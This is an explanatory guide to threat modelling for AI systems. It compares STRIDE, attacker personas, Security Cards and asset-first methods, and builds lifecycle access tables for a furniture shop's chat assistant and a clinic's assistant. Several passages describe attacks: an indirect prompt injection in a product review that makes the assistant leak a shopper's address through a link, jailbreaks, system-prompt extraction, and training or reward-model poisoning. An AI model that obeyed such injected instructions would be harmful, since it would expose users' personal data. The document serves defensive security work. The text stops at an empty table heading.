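# Who belongs in the threat model for an AI system, and how to list them

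## What a threat model is and who the parties to an AI system are

A threat model is a written statement of what somebody wants to protect in a system, for whose benefit, from whom, and what access and abilities those people have. Threat modelling developed in computer security, and organisations now apply it to AI systems too. A threat actor (also called an attacker or adversary) is a party that could deliberately harm the system or use it to cause harm. An asset is anything worth protecting, such as customer records, a person's safety, the correctness of a model's answers, or the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves).

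Most modern threat modelling uses four questions, whose wording the security consultant Adam Shostack worked out between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why the wording matters. The first question is "What are we working on?" A whiteboard sketch is enough of an answer, though many teams turn it into a data flow diagram, which shows the system's outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Shostack avoids "What are we building?" because it can lead a team to reopen everything that already exists, when the parts it can easily change are the ones it is changing now. The second question is "What can go wrong?" Specialists often use a mnemonic such as STRIDE here, but the plain wording lets people without that training answer and avoids arguments over what counts as a threat.

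A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, removing it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else, or by dropping a feature that isn't worth securing. The last question is "Did we do a good job?". In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, ask about a "good enough" job instead, which is kinder to beginners. Shostack sees merit in that version but prefers the original because "good enough" is hard to judge and the softer wording draws attention away from improvement over the years.

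Answering the four questions involves thinking about actors. Many things go wrong because somebody wants them to, so "What can go wrong?" leads to the people who might want that. The questions also refer to "we", and the answers depend on who that is. Shostack holds that people always model threats from some perspective, and do it better when they state which. For example, a shop with a chatbot on its website will think first of people who cheat the shop, while a shopper might start with what the shop does with the chat logs. The Manifesto's working group also warns that a team can pay too much attention to adversaries, assets or techniques and lose sight of the system as a whole.

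ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses a narrower definition that covers only security threats, and only during a system's design and development. That period is probably too short for AI, because the model, its tools and the people with access can all change after launch.

### The parties

Suppose an online furniture shop rents a language model from an AI company and uses it as a chat assistant on its website. The assistant reads product pages and customer reviews, looks up orders, and can issue refunds.

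| Party | Definition | At the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The organisation that trains or adapts the model | The AI company |
| Deployer | The organisation that builds the model into a product or service and offers it to users | The shop |
| Platform | A company that hosts, serves or distributes models or their add-ons | The cloud provider that runs the model |
| User | A person who gives the running system instructions through its normal interface | A shopper typing in the chat window |
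| Third party | Anyone else who can affect the system or feel its effects | A supplier who writes product descriptions; someone who posted a review last year |
| Affected person | Someone the system can harm, whether or not they use it | A child living beside a bookcase that the assistant wrongly described as stable |
| Insider | A person with privileged access given for work | A support worker who can read the chat logs; a contractor who labels them for training |

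The names describe positions, and one organisation may hold several, as ETSI also says of its own list of roles. For example, a company that trains a model, hosts it and sells its own chatbot is developer, platform and deployer. "Insider" and "affected person" overlap with the other names, because an insider works for one of the organisations in the table and an affected person may or may not be a user.

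NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards institute, divides the parties more finely. It separates cloud providers from model-hosting sites and app stores, and adds outside evaluators, academic researchers, government agencies and the public. NIST drew up the list to show who can help prevent misuse, so it doesn't present any of them as a threat, but the list works just as well for identifying where harm could come from. For example, a cloud provider can guard a model's weights, but the weights can also leak from it.

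### The form of an entry

"Hackers" is not a usable entry in a threat model, because it gives a defender nothing to act on. A usable entry fits one sentence: this actor, with this access and ability, seeks this goal, through this asset, at this person's cost. The last part is the one that teams most easily leave out, especially when the person who pays is not a customer. Here is the sentence filled in three ways for the furniture shop:

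- A fraudster who can post product reviews, and can write instructions in plain English, seeks shoppers' names and addresses, through the order records that the assistant can open, at the cost of whoever asks about that product.
- A swindler with nothing but the chat window seeks a convincing notice about a delayed delivery, through the assistant's command of the shop's tone, at the cost of the strangers who will receive the notice and pay a false fee.
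- A parent with the same chat window, and no reason to doubt the answer, seeks to learn whether a bookcase needs fixing to the wall, through the correctness of the assistant's advice, at the cost of a child if the advice is wrong.

The fraudster attacks the system by making it do something the shop never intended. The swindler misuses a system that is working as intended, since the assistant should be able to write a polite delivery notice. The parent is not a threat actor, and the harm involves no malice. The shop could stop the fraudster by preventing the model from accessing order records while it reads reviews, but this wouldn't stop the swindler. The shop might catch the swindler only by noticing an account that repeatedly asks for such notices. To protect the parent, the shop has to test the assistant's safety advice and put the assembly instructions next to the answer.

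People often confuse these cases, partly because a jailbreak belongs to two of them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past the restrictions its developer or deployer placed on it, so someone who uses one is attacking the safeguards in order to misuse the model. The swindler doesn't need a jailbreak, because the request looks innocent.

Published guidance also differs on whether to include accidental harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks (NIST AI 100-2), leaves out flaws such as inaccuracy that cause failures without an adversary. NIST's misuse draft also leaves out accidental harm. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* covers both motivated adversaries and what the company calls accidental misuse, in which people credit a system with more intelligence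 than it has, use its output outside the setting it was made for, or accept its errors, typically because the design makes errors hard to spot. A team that took its list of actors only from the attack taxonomy would include the fraudster but miss the parent.

The fraudster's review is a prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct prompt injection, a user types text that makes the model follow the user's instructions over the deployer's. In an indirect one, the text is in content that the model reads for someone else, so its author doesn't need to use the system. At the shop, the review might contain a sentence telling the assistant to look up the current shopper's order and put the address inside a web link. When a shopper asks whether the lamp is any good, the assistant reads the reviews and includes the link in its reply. Clicking the link sends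 the address to the fraudster's server. Vassilev and colleagues describe working demonstrations of leaks through attacker-controlled links, including one in which the injected text makes the model coax the user into revealing their name.

They also point out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the system's primary user, who is the attacker in a direct injection. One person can therefore have several roles. Suppose a shopper buys a table, types into the chat that a manager has already approved a double refund, and then asks about the lamp with the poisoned review. That shopper is a customer, an attacker and a victim in the same conversation. A list that divides people into trusted and hostile cannot show this, so it is better to write one entry for each thing a person might do or suffer.

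### Goal, knowledge and capability

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and the 2025 taxonomy gives the standard terms for each.

Vassilev and colleagues sort the goals of attacks on generative AI into four categories. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely use of the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce what the attacker wants, such as a recommendation for a fraudulent product. In a privacy compromise, the attacker steals restricted information about the model itself or from records it can read. Misuse enablement, the aim of a jailbreak, means getting around technical restrictions on what the system will produce.

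Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the same interface as everybody else, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to see how a defence holds up in the worst case.

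An attacker's place on the scale can shift. Attack strings that people develop on openly downloadable models, where they can inspect everything, sometimes work on closed models too. Attackers can also learn about a system by querying it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the hidden system prompts (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) for certain combinations of model and dataset. A threat model that assumes outsiders will stay ignorant of the system is therefore fragile.

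In this vocabulary, capability means what the attacker controls. The taxonomy lists four kinds for generative AI, and each is one that some people have without breaking into anything.

| Capability | What the attacker controls | Who may hold it in the ordinary course of things | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | The prompts that go to the model | Any user | Jailbreaks; extraction of the system prompt |
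| Resource control | Documents or web pages that the model reads while running | Reviewers, suppliers, anyone who can send an e-mail | Indirect prompt injection |
| Training data control | Some of the examples the model learns from | Owners of websites that developers copy; data annotators | Poisoning, for instance a hidden phrase that later switches off refusals |
| Model control | The model's parameters | The developer; anyone who downloads open weights; customers of a fine-tuning service | Removal of safety training |

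The taxonomy covers most of the entry sentence. Both include the goal, and the taxonomy's knowledge and capability dimensions supply much of "access and ability". Skill, money and time need to be listed separately, because a teenager and an intelligence service who each control a web page have the same capability in the taxonomy. The taxonomy also has no dimension for the person harmed. That omission is reasonable in a classification of attacks, but a team writing a threat model has to add that person.

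### Why AI changes the list

Most of the vocabulary above also applies to ordinary software, which has users, insiders and attackers too. Microsoft names three properties of AI systems that call for a different threat model: they follow instructions wherever they find them, they behave probabilistically, and they act through tools and memory. Each property adds people to the list of parties or makes those already on it more dangerous.

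A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, which attackers exploited for years by typing commands into web forms. Programmers fixed that by having the database treat whatever arrives through the form strictly as data. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it, and has no built-in place for such a separation. Security engineers would separate the two with a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of the system, but the model enforces none inside a prompt. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI assistant to approve it for interview, and the model may follow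 the instruction. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent this, though he describes research on the problem as lively. Everyone whose words can reach the model therefore belongs on the list of actors, including job applicants and product reviewers.

Probabilistic behaviour means that the same input can produce different outputs. As Microsoft points out, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide, so ordinary users will encounter it even when nobody is attacking the system. Microsoft also notes that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects, which suggests that these failures will harm speakers of some languages and dialects more often than others. Deliberate attackers also benefit, because they can keep trying. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current tests may underestimate what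 people with more time, resources or luck can find.

Any party on the list could do more harm when the model has tools. An agent, meaning a system in which a model repeatedly chooses actions and sees their results, can send e-mails, run code or pay out money, and whoever steers the model gains those powers. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if they gave the attacker the tools directly. On that assumption, the fraudster at the furniture shop, who has no account there and can only post reviews, could open order records and issue refunds. David C passes on a simple remedy from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is to limit a model's privileges to those of a given party while it processes that party's material. A reviewer cannot look up other people's orders, so the assistant should not be able to either while it processes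 a review.

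## Where to start: with attackers, with assets or with the system

An entry in a threat model connects an actor to an asset through some part of the system, so a team can start from any of the three. Shostack, in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, uses a house as an example. Someone starting from assets thinks about the jewellery and the family photographs, someone starting from the house's design looks at the wall, the picture window and the easily climbed tree, and someone starting from attackers worries about burglars. All three might buy the same lock, but each starting point makes some things easy to forget, and a team listing actors can forget a whole group of people.

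### Starting with the system

The best-known method of this kind is STRIDE. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented it in 1999 and Microsoft adopted it in 2002, according to Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018), in *Threat Modeling*; security teams have since adapted it to AI. The letters stand for six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: pretending to be another person or program.
- Tampering: changing data or code without permission.
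- Repudiation: denying that one did something.
- Information disclosure: showing information to someone who shouldn't see it.
- Denial of service: making the system unavailable to the people who need it.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining powers that one isn't supposed to have.

The procedure has four steps, which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, lay out. The team first draws a data flow diagram and writes down its security assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen in on the network. The diagram's elements are external entities (the outside parties), processes, data stores and data flows. In the second step, the team matches each element to the threats that can apply to it:

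| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | x | | x | | | |
| Data flow | | x | | x | x | |
| Data store | | x | | x | x | |
| Process | x | x | x | x | x | x |

The number of pairs grows quickly. A simple drawing of the furniture shop's assistant might have two external entities (a shopper and a reviewer), two processes (the assistant and the form that accepts reviews), two data stores (reviews and orders) and six data flows. These 12 elements give the team 40 pairs to consider, with 4 for the external entities, 12 for the processes, 6 for the stores and 18 for the flows. Teams can shorten the work by treating similar elements as one.

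The third step is to find concrete threats. The standard reference book on STRIDE has 12 tree-shaped checklists for this. The team works through the ones that fit each pair and drops any threats that its assumptions rule out. For example, flaws in encryption don't matter in a system that encrypts nothing. Finally, the team documents the threats that remain. STRIDE has no set format for this, but security engineers often write misuse cases, which are short accounts of how somebody could abuse the system.

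The team can complete this procedure without naming an attacker. It asks whether someone could alter the stored reviews, but doesn't have to say who. People appear in the drawing as external entities, to which only two of the six threats apply. The team considers whether someone might impersonate the reviewer and whether the reviewer might deny having written the review, but not what the reviewer wants.

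A careful team would probably still list the fraudster with the poisoned review under elevation of privilege, since the review gives its author power over the order records. The swindler who asks for a convincing delivery notice doesn't fit any of the six categories. A support worker who can read the chat logs will appear only if somebody thinks to draw the support desk. The drawing leaves out the child beside the bookcase because the child exchanges no data with the system.

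### Starting with attackers

Persona non Grata, a method from DePaul University, begins with an invented but detailed attacker. Nancy Mead works at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Department of Defense funds. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, gives the steps:

1. Motivation: does this person want money, revenge, recognition or just a laugh?
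2. Goals: what does the person intend to do, and how do they plan to get away with it?
3. Skills: what can the person do, and what else do they have, such as access to equipment or friends with the right knowledge?
4. Misuse cases: what sequence of actions would achieve the goals?

Mead's example is "Mike", a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town and was later turned down for a job there. He wants to release sewage into the local parks and rivers and make it look like a malfunction, so that the public blames the town and his old employer. He knows the control computers and the radio protocols. In his misuse case, he steals a computer and a radio from his former employer, sets up a fake pumping station, switches off the alarms and orders the real stations to release sewage. Mead based him on Vitek Boden, who was convicted after a real release of sewage in Maroochy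 Shire, Australia, in 2000. An analyst using STRIDE could have found that the radio link was open to spoofing, but a drawing of the pumping network would probably not have included a former contractor.

The Security Cards, from the University of Washington, are a looser brainstorming aid. The deck has 42 cards in four groups, or dimensions, which Shevchenko and colleagues list in full.

| Dimension | Cards | Some of the topics |
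|---|---|---|
| Human impact | 9 | Physical well-being, emotional well-being, relationships, personal data |
| Adversary's motivations | 13 | Money, malice or revenge, desire or obsession, curiosity or boredom |
| Adversary's resources | 11 | Inside knowledge, inside capabilities, expertise, time |
| Adversary's methods | 9 | Manipulation or coercion, indirect attack, attack cover-up |

Participants rank the cards in each dimension by how relevant and risky they are for the system, and discuss the ranking. Combining cards can suggest people that a drawing might miss. At the furniture shop, "relationships", "desire or obsession" and "inside capabilities" together might suggest a support worker who searches the chat logs for an ex-partner's new address.

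Teams can also borrow a list of attackers. *Attacker Lists*, an appendix to Shostack's book on threat modelling (2014), reprints several. One from Intel includes vendors, business partners, and disgruntled, reckless and untrained employees, as well as spies and thieves. Another, from Microsoft, sorts "anti-users" by motivation and skill, using FBI data on real attacks. Shostack is not very optimistic about the lists, because many projects have failed when they tried to build such models. He hopes that ready-made ones will at least let a team find out sooner whether the approach suits it.

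The Software Engineering Institute combined the two attacker-first methods in its 2018 hybrid method. A team agrees on definitions, business goals and assets, then brainstorms with the cards. The participants should include the system's users or buyers, its engineers and security experts, and they shouldn't reject unlikely ideas yet. They write down which people and assets an attack could affect, who might attack and how. For each way of attacking, they check that they have a persona capable of it. They remove personas with no realistic means of attack only after this check, then write misuse cases for the rest. For each remaining threat, they record the actor, purpose, target, action, result, severity and type, which they can carry over into a formal risk assessment.

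The hybrid method has a short track record. The institute applied it to a small example and then to a medium-sized real project. Mead (2021) acknowledges in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* that the project's managers had the method adapted to their interests and that the work led to no general conclusions.

### Starting with assets

In its 2026 advice on AI systems, Microsoft recommends starting with assets rather than attacks. Its list of common assets begins with users' safety and their trust in the system's outputs, followed by private data, the integrity of prompts and instructions, and the integrity of an agent's actions. Microsoft thinks teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust or correctness, even though failures there do the most lasting damage. Naming them also makes a team decide what the system should never do. The advice turns to the adversary only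 after this, covering who they are, what they want and how the system could help them.

Starting with assets brings in the parent at the furniture shop immediately, because correct safety advice is an asset whether or not anybody attacks it. The child is more likely to be missed, because Microsoft's wording is "user safety" and the child is not a user. A team would do better to write "safety" and then ask whose safety is at stake.

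*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper by Intel researchers, proposes a more technical version. It identifies eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring the model, the results of that validation or monitoring, and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training and design). It then lists nine things an attacker might be able to do to an asset. Four are ways of reading it: inspecting all of it, inspecting part of it, inferring its properties indirectly, and observing when and how often the system uses it. Four are ways of writing to it: changing anything, making limited changes, influencing it through a related asset, and contributing to it (adding material without being able to read what is already there). The ninth is making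 the asset unavailable.

"Contribute" is the most useful of these for finding people. Suppose an attacker can rewrite the description of an add-on tool, which the system then inserts into the model's prompt. They control all of the description but can only contribute to the prompt as a whole, since they can't see what the user typed. Even this limited power is enough for a prompt injection. A reviewer at the furniture shop can also contribute to the assistant's input in this way. A team can therefore list the actors by asking who could read, change or contribute to each asset.

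Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel contrast starting from assets with starting from known attacks. A team using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, takes one attack, checks whether each step would work against its product, and then repeats the process for the next attack. A team that has analysed its assets can reuse that analysis, checking a new attack only against the weaknesses it has already recorded. The method also helps when a company rents a model it cannot inspect, because the team writes down its assumptions about the model. The researchers support their case with a worked example, a company assistant that retrieves documents. The example shows how to do the analysis, but it can't show whether the method would help teams find more weaknesses.

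Starting with assets has drawbacks. Intel's eight asset types are all parts of an AI system, and none is a person's safety, so the list would lead a team to the reviewer but not to the child. People also disagree about what "asset" means. Shostack says that some take it to mean any box in the diagram, such as a web server, and "that way lies madness"; he reserves it for things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny to others. In an older post on its threat modelling process, Microsoft cites listing assets as a step that is much easier for experts, and asks what assets a graphics library has. A chat assistant's assets are easier to list, but a team may still struggle to decide whether "trust" is one asset or several.

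### The dispute over attackers

Shostack has long argued against starting from attackers, most directly in *Modeling Attackers and Their Motives*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He says there that people who focus on attackers often miss other attackers and misunderstand what the ones they have studied will do. Vivid details about one group draw attention away from others, and details of last year's attack can make a change of method harder to notice. He observes that the CIA failed to predict both the collapse of the Soviet Union and the rise of ISIS, and doubts that an ordinary company will do better at intelligence analysis. Most of the supposedly sophisticated groups were getting in through phishing, and a company that can't stop or detect phishing has more useful work to do than studying motives.

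His second objection is about teaching. In *Think Like An Attacker* (2008), on the same blog, he compares that advice to telling somebody to "just ride the bike!" It may help a few experts, but he would start with the software's design, which its engineers already know. In his magazine article on reinvigorating the process, he adds that attacker-driven modelling works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine and less well against loosely organised, anonymous hackers. If a team does want to begin with attackers, he suggests a small standard set of written personas. He still accepts, in *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), also on the blog, that defenders must pay attention to what real attackers do.

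The objection is persuasive against studying a few groups in detail, which was the subject of his post on motives. It is weaker against a broad list of everyone who might cause harm. If the danger is overlooking attackers, a longer list with less detail per entry seems a reasonable remedy.

A broad list tends to bring out insiders. In a course on voting machines, *Advanced Threat Modeling (ATM)* (Mead, 2017) lists the possible adversaries as voters, election officials, the manufacturer's engineers and maintenance staff, the makers of the hardware, add-on components and compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code), and any combination of these. Nearly all of them have legitimate access. When students invented hostile personas for a drone system, the combined picture of threats to the lead drone included a vengeful drone engineer and a bored, greedy drone pilot, as well as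 an activist and a famous hacker.

Shostack (2022) himself reports in *Fast, Cheap, Good* a common criticism that existing methods miss threats arising from gender, race, age or disability, and threats to people whom a system affects invisibly, such as passers-by under facial recognition on a city street. But a list of attackers would also miss many of these people, because they are harmed without attacking anything. The human impact cards are the part of the attacker-first methods that would bring them in, and a team can use those cards wherever it starts.

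The same article describes Security Fictions, a role-playing game in which one person plays an enemy of the system and an engineer plays an insider willing to help. The enemy might, for example, want to find out where a user is. In a small trial, developers without security training came up with realistic threats, and one user interface designer found an attack that depended on a misleading interface feature. The developers needed only a role and a few minutes of explanation, which suggests that Shostack's teaching problem has at least a partial solution.

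### What happened when teams tried the methods

The Software Engineering Institute compared STRIDE, the Security Cards and Persona non Grata in 2015 and 2016. More than 250 people took part, including novices, practitioners returning to study and working professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one of two systems, an aircraft maintenance application or a drone, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers checked which of the threat types professionals had identified also appeared in the teams' reports.

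The published comparison covers 13 teams that used STRIDE, 23 that used the Security Cards and 17 that used Persona non Grata. The STRIDE teams varied greatly in what they reported. Together, the Security Cards teams found the most types of threat, but they also varied considerably. The Persona non Grata teams covered a narrower range and were the most consistent. According to Mead's slides, teams did not report a majority of the valid threats with any of the methods.

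Shevchenko and colleagues write that the Security Cards help to identify almost all types of threat. This is consistent with the poor results of individual teams if "almost all" describes what the teams found together, because 23 teams can cover nearly every type while each team misses most of them. The number of teams may also explain some of the cards' lead, since 23 teams have more chances than 13 to find a rare threat. Teams using the cards also listed many threats outside the professionals' set. Shevchenko and colleagues count these as false positives, whereas Mead leaves open that some were merely unusual. The difference matters for a list of actors, because a team making one hopes to find unusual people.

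Scandariato and colleagues evaluated STRIDE on its own, with 57 master's students at KU Leuven in Belgium over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a newspaper publisher's online system that had no security controls yet. The teams were trained in STRIDE, received about 50 pages of documentation, and spent an average of 25 hours each on the work. Two of the researchers then judged every reported threat.

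The results need two measures: precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall, the share of existing threats that the team reported. One team reported 18 correct threats and 3 incorrect ones, and overlooked 44. Its precision was 18 out of 21, or 0.86, and its recall was 18 out of 62, or 0.29. A reader could trust most of the team's list, but it lacked more than two thirds of the existing threats.

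| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students and teams | 41 in 10 teams | 16 in 4 teams |
| System | No security controls | Controls for login and permissions |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Average recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Valid threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The rate of 1.8 an hour excludes the time spent writing up the threats. Including that time halves the rate to 0.9. One team of five, which found 53 threats and missed only 2, also raised the average recall a lot. Without that team, the average for the first two years drops to about 0.29.

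In this sample, the researchers found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it identified. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that rated the third step as harder tended to identify more threats, perhaps because they better understood the size of the task.

Recall was probably even lower than these numbers, because Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked only if it appeared in STRIDE's own catalogue, applied to the system and was missing from the report. Kinds of harm outside the catalogue could never count as overlooked. At the furniture shop, a STRIDE team could score a perfect 1.0 on this measure without mentioning the swindler.

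Although STRIDE starts with the system, it did help the students consider one kind of victim. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements both before and after the analysis. Beforehand, they simply assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they often considered that customers also need to know they are dealing with the genuine publisher, because a scammer might imitate it. The researchers treat this observation as preliminary because there were only four teams.

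Both studies relied largely on learners, and neither tested an AI system. Both also counted threats, whereas testing an actor list would require counting the people identified. A team could do well on the studies' measure by reporting five threats from one outsider and none from an insider. In 2021, Mead still listed trials of the methods on machine-learning systems as an idea for future research. In a more recent experiment, *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025), 38 bachelor's students used three ways of drawing threats and reported how acceptable they found them. Two of the three proved broadly acceptable, which helps a team choose a notation but not decide where to start.

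In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues describe introducing threat modelling to professionals at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. TechBeacon reported that 23 of the 25 staff who took the training were still using its ideas after 30 days, and the organisation blocked 541 additional intrusion attempts in the first four months. The results are encouraging for threat modelling in general, but the trial didn't compare starting with attackers, with assets or with the system.

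### Choosing a start

A team that is building or changing a system should probably start with a drawing of it. Its engineers know the design, and the drawing lets everyone else refer to specific parts of it. To list the actors, the team should also write beside every external entity and every arrow who supplies the data and who else could, a question that STRIDE leaves out.

STRIDE is of little use before there is a design to draw, so Mead places it slightly later in development. Starting with attackers is better at that early stage, and also for systems where grudges, jealousy or inside knowledge are likely to matter. Persona non Grata is the safer choice for a team that wants consistent results and can accept a narrow range. The Security Cards suit a team that wants unusual ideas and has time to discard the bad ones. A small company with an hour to spare could play a round of Security Fictions,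 which takes 15 to 60 minutes once someone has prepared a scenario.

Assets are the best place to start when a team can't see much of the system or when the worst outcome needs no attacker. A company that rents its model has this limited view, and so do people outside the organisation. In the abstract of a 2025 paper, included in *Papers and Talks by Adam Shostack*, Shostack makes the related point that a scientist, a consumer or somebody analysing a government's new system has different information, skills and choices from the people who built it, which affects the methods they can use. A tool that gives safety or medical advice can injure someone with a wrong answer even if nobody attacks it.

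Most AI products would benefit from a second pass that starts from a different method. In the institute's study, teams using some of the methods never found certain types of threat, and in Leuven extra hours with one method brought no clear gain. An afternoon with a different method is therefore probably more useful than another afternoon with the same one. At the furniture shop, the team would find the shopper and the reviewer from the drawing, the child by asking whose safety is at stake, and the support worker with an ex-partner from the cards.

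## Listing everyone who has access at each stage of the lifecycle

Drawing the system, listing its assets and inventing attackers each bring some people to mind, but in no particular order, and a team still has to search for the rest. An access table gives that search some structure, with one row per party and one column per stage of the system's lifecycle. Each cell shows what that party can read, change or influence at that stage. Influencing something means affecting it without being able to change it directly, as a reviewer does by writing text that a model will later read.

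A team can build the table in four steps:

1. Divide the system's life into stages, from the collection of training data to the day somebody switches the system off.
2. List what exists at each stage, such as training examples, model weights, standing instructions, logs and passwords.
3. Ask who can read, change or influence each of these things, including people to whom nobody meant to give access.
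4. Add a row whenever the answer differs from every row already there. If it matches an existing row, add the name to that row.

In this invented example, a clinic rents a language model from an AI company, which runs the model on a cloud host's computers. The clinic uses it as an assistant for patients and staff. Patients log in to chat with the assistant on the clinic's website, and they can give a relative a helper's login that works for bookings but not for medical records. The assistant reads the clinic's e-mail and drafts replies, searches patient records, and makes appointments through another company's booking tool. An IT contractor connected these systems using some free software libraries, and gave the assistant a single account that can open every patient's record. The clinic has agreed to let the AI company train later versions of the model on some of the chats, with names removed.

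### Where one stage ends and the next begins

Most lifecycle diagrams follow the order in which engineers work, so one box can contain two activities that different people could sabotage. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the lifecycle for security analysis, starting a new stage where there is a material change in who has access, which artefacts are exposed, or how people reach them, including their privileges and any login they must pass. A change in one of these can be enough. For example, end users are the likely attackers whether the target is the model's servers or its answers, but overloading a server is a different attack from injecting a prompt, so the two belong to separate stages.

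The result is 32 stages in four layers.

| Layer | Stages | What happens there | One stage, and what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 6 | People collect, clean and label training data | Annotation: a labeller falsifies labels or sees private data |
| Model | 9 | The developer trains, tests and packages the model | Signing: somebody gets hold of the key that proves a model is genuine |
| Distribution | 5 | The model and its software travel to whoever will run them | Updates: a malicious one installs itself, often with no manual review |
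| Application | 12 | The model runs, uses tools and eventually retires | Decommissioning: an old access key still works |

Batzolis and colleagues introduce thirteen of these as separate stages because earlier frameworks mostly folded them into others or left them out. Decommissioning is probably the easiest to forget. Besides using the old keys, an attacker may be able to extract data from a retired model's weights or claim the name the model used to be available under.

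Their worked example separates two kinds of training that other frameworks often treat as one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on pairs of instructions and responses. The data curators who prepare the pairs could slip in a harmful one, such as a question about chest pain answered with advice to wait until Monday. In preference training, which Batzolis and colleagues call alignment, evaluators rank responses from best to worst. A reward model learns from these rankings to score responses, and the developer trains the main model to earn higher scores. An evaluator could corrupt this process by ranking careless answers above careful ones, and someone who trains the reward model could build a hidden flaw into it.

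The two activities therefore differ in who could do the damage, what they would tamper with, how they would do it, and which defences would work. A team that put both activities in one stage might check every written example for planted instructions and never check the rankings.

Daily use can also feed back into training, because developers may train later versions on what users type. A patient who chats with the clinic's assistant today may have a small influence on a future model, so patients need an entry under both training and daily use.

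Batzolis and colleagues sort the possible attackers into four classes:

- **External adversaries** have no legitimate access and work through indirect channels, such as public web pages that developers copy for training.
- **Insiders** have privileged access to material inside the development process. Annotators and preference evaluators are the main examples.
- **Supply-chain intermediaries** control the model or its software on the way from development to deployment. Some operate infrastructure, such as a model hub, and others maintain software libraries.
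- **End users** have valid logins and use the ordinary interface, but may abuse it.

End users are a separate class because the measures that keep strangers out don't stop them. The deployer has to check their inputs, filter the model's outputs and limit what the model can do.

The four classes don't cover every party. An annotator who falsifies labels is an insider, but there is no class for an AI company that breaks its own promise about customers' chats, for the deployer, or for the people a system harms. Batzolis and colleagues do discuss developers and deployers, but as organisations with legal duties. They add that a deployer usually can't see the decisions made earlier in development, which is a good reason to give the developer its own row.

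Batzolis and colleagues built the model by analysing earlier frameworks, security research and regulations, without measuring anything. They call their boundary rule a heuristic, and they map three kinds of attack onto the stages as illustrations rather than validation. So there is no evidence yet that a team using 32 stages would find more people with access than a team using five.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 threats, 26 from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. In this collection, attackers most often targeted testing, inference (running the model), training and data collection, which is a reason to cover development as well as daily use. The collection doesn't show how common each attack is, because more than half of the threats came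 from papers, and researchers choose what to study.

The full model, including its operational and governance parts, has 53 units. Batzolis and colleagues suggest that organisations start with the four layers, then add the thirteen new stages, and adopt the rest as their security work matures. A small deployer could reasonably stop early and use the finest divisions for the part of the lifecycle it controls. The clinic cannot see the data or the training, so it combines those two layers into one column. It calls distribution "delivery" and splits the application layer into set-up, daily use and retirement. If it began to fine-tune its own model, it would need to split the training column.

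A team can take its stages from the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, but NIST released a draft successor in November 2026. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Batzolis and colleagues criticise the 2025 edition for treating everything before deployment as a single training phase, which hides the difference between an annotator and a model hub.

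### Ready-made lists of roles

Standards bodies and lawmakers have published lists of the parties around an AI system, which a team can use as reminders of whom to include. Standards bodies' lists include NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, an appendix to its AI Risk Management Framework, and those in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), and the ETSI security standard. The EU's AI Act defines six kinds of "operator", and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (Fabiano, 2025) maps them across the whole law.

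| List | Parties it names | Parties at the clinic without a role of their own |
|---|---|---|
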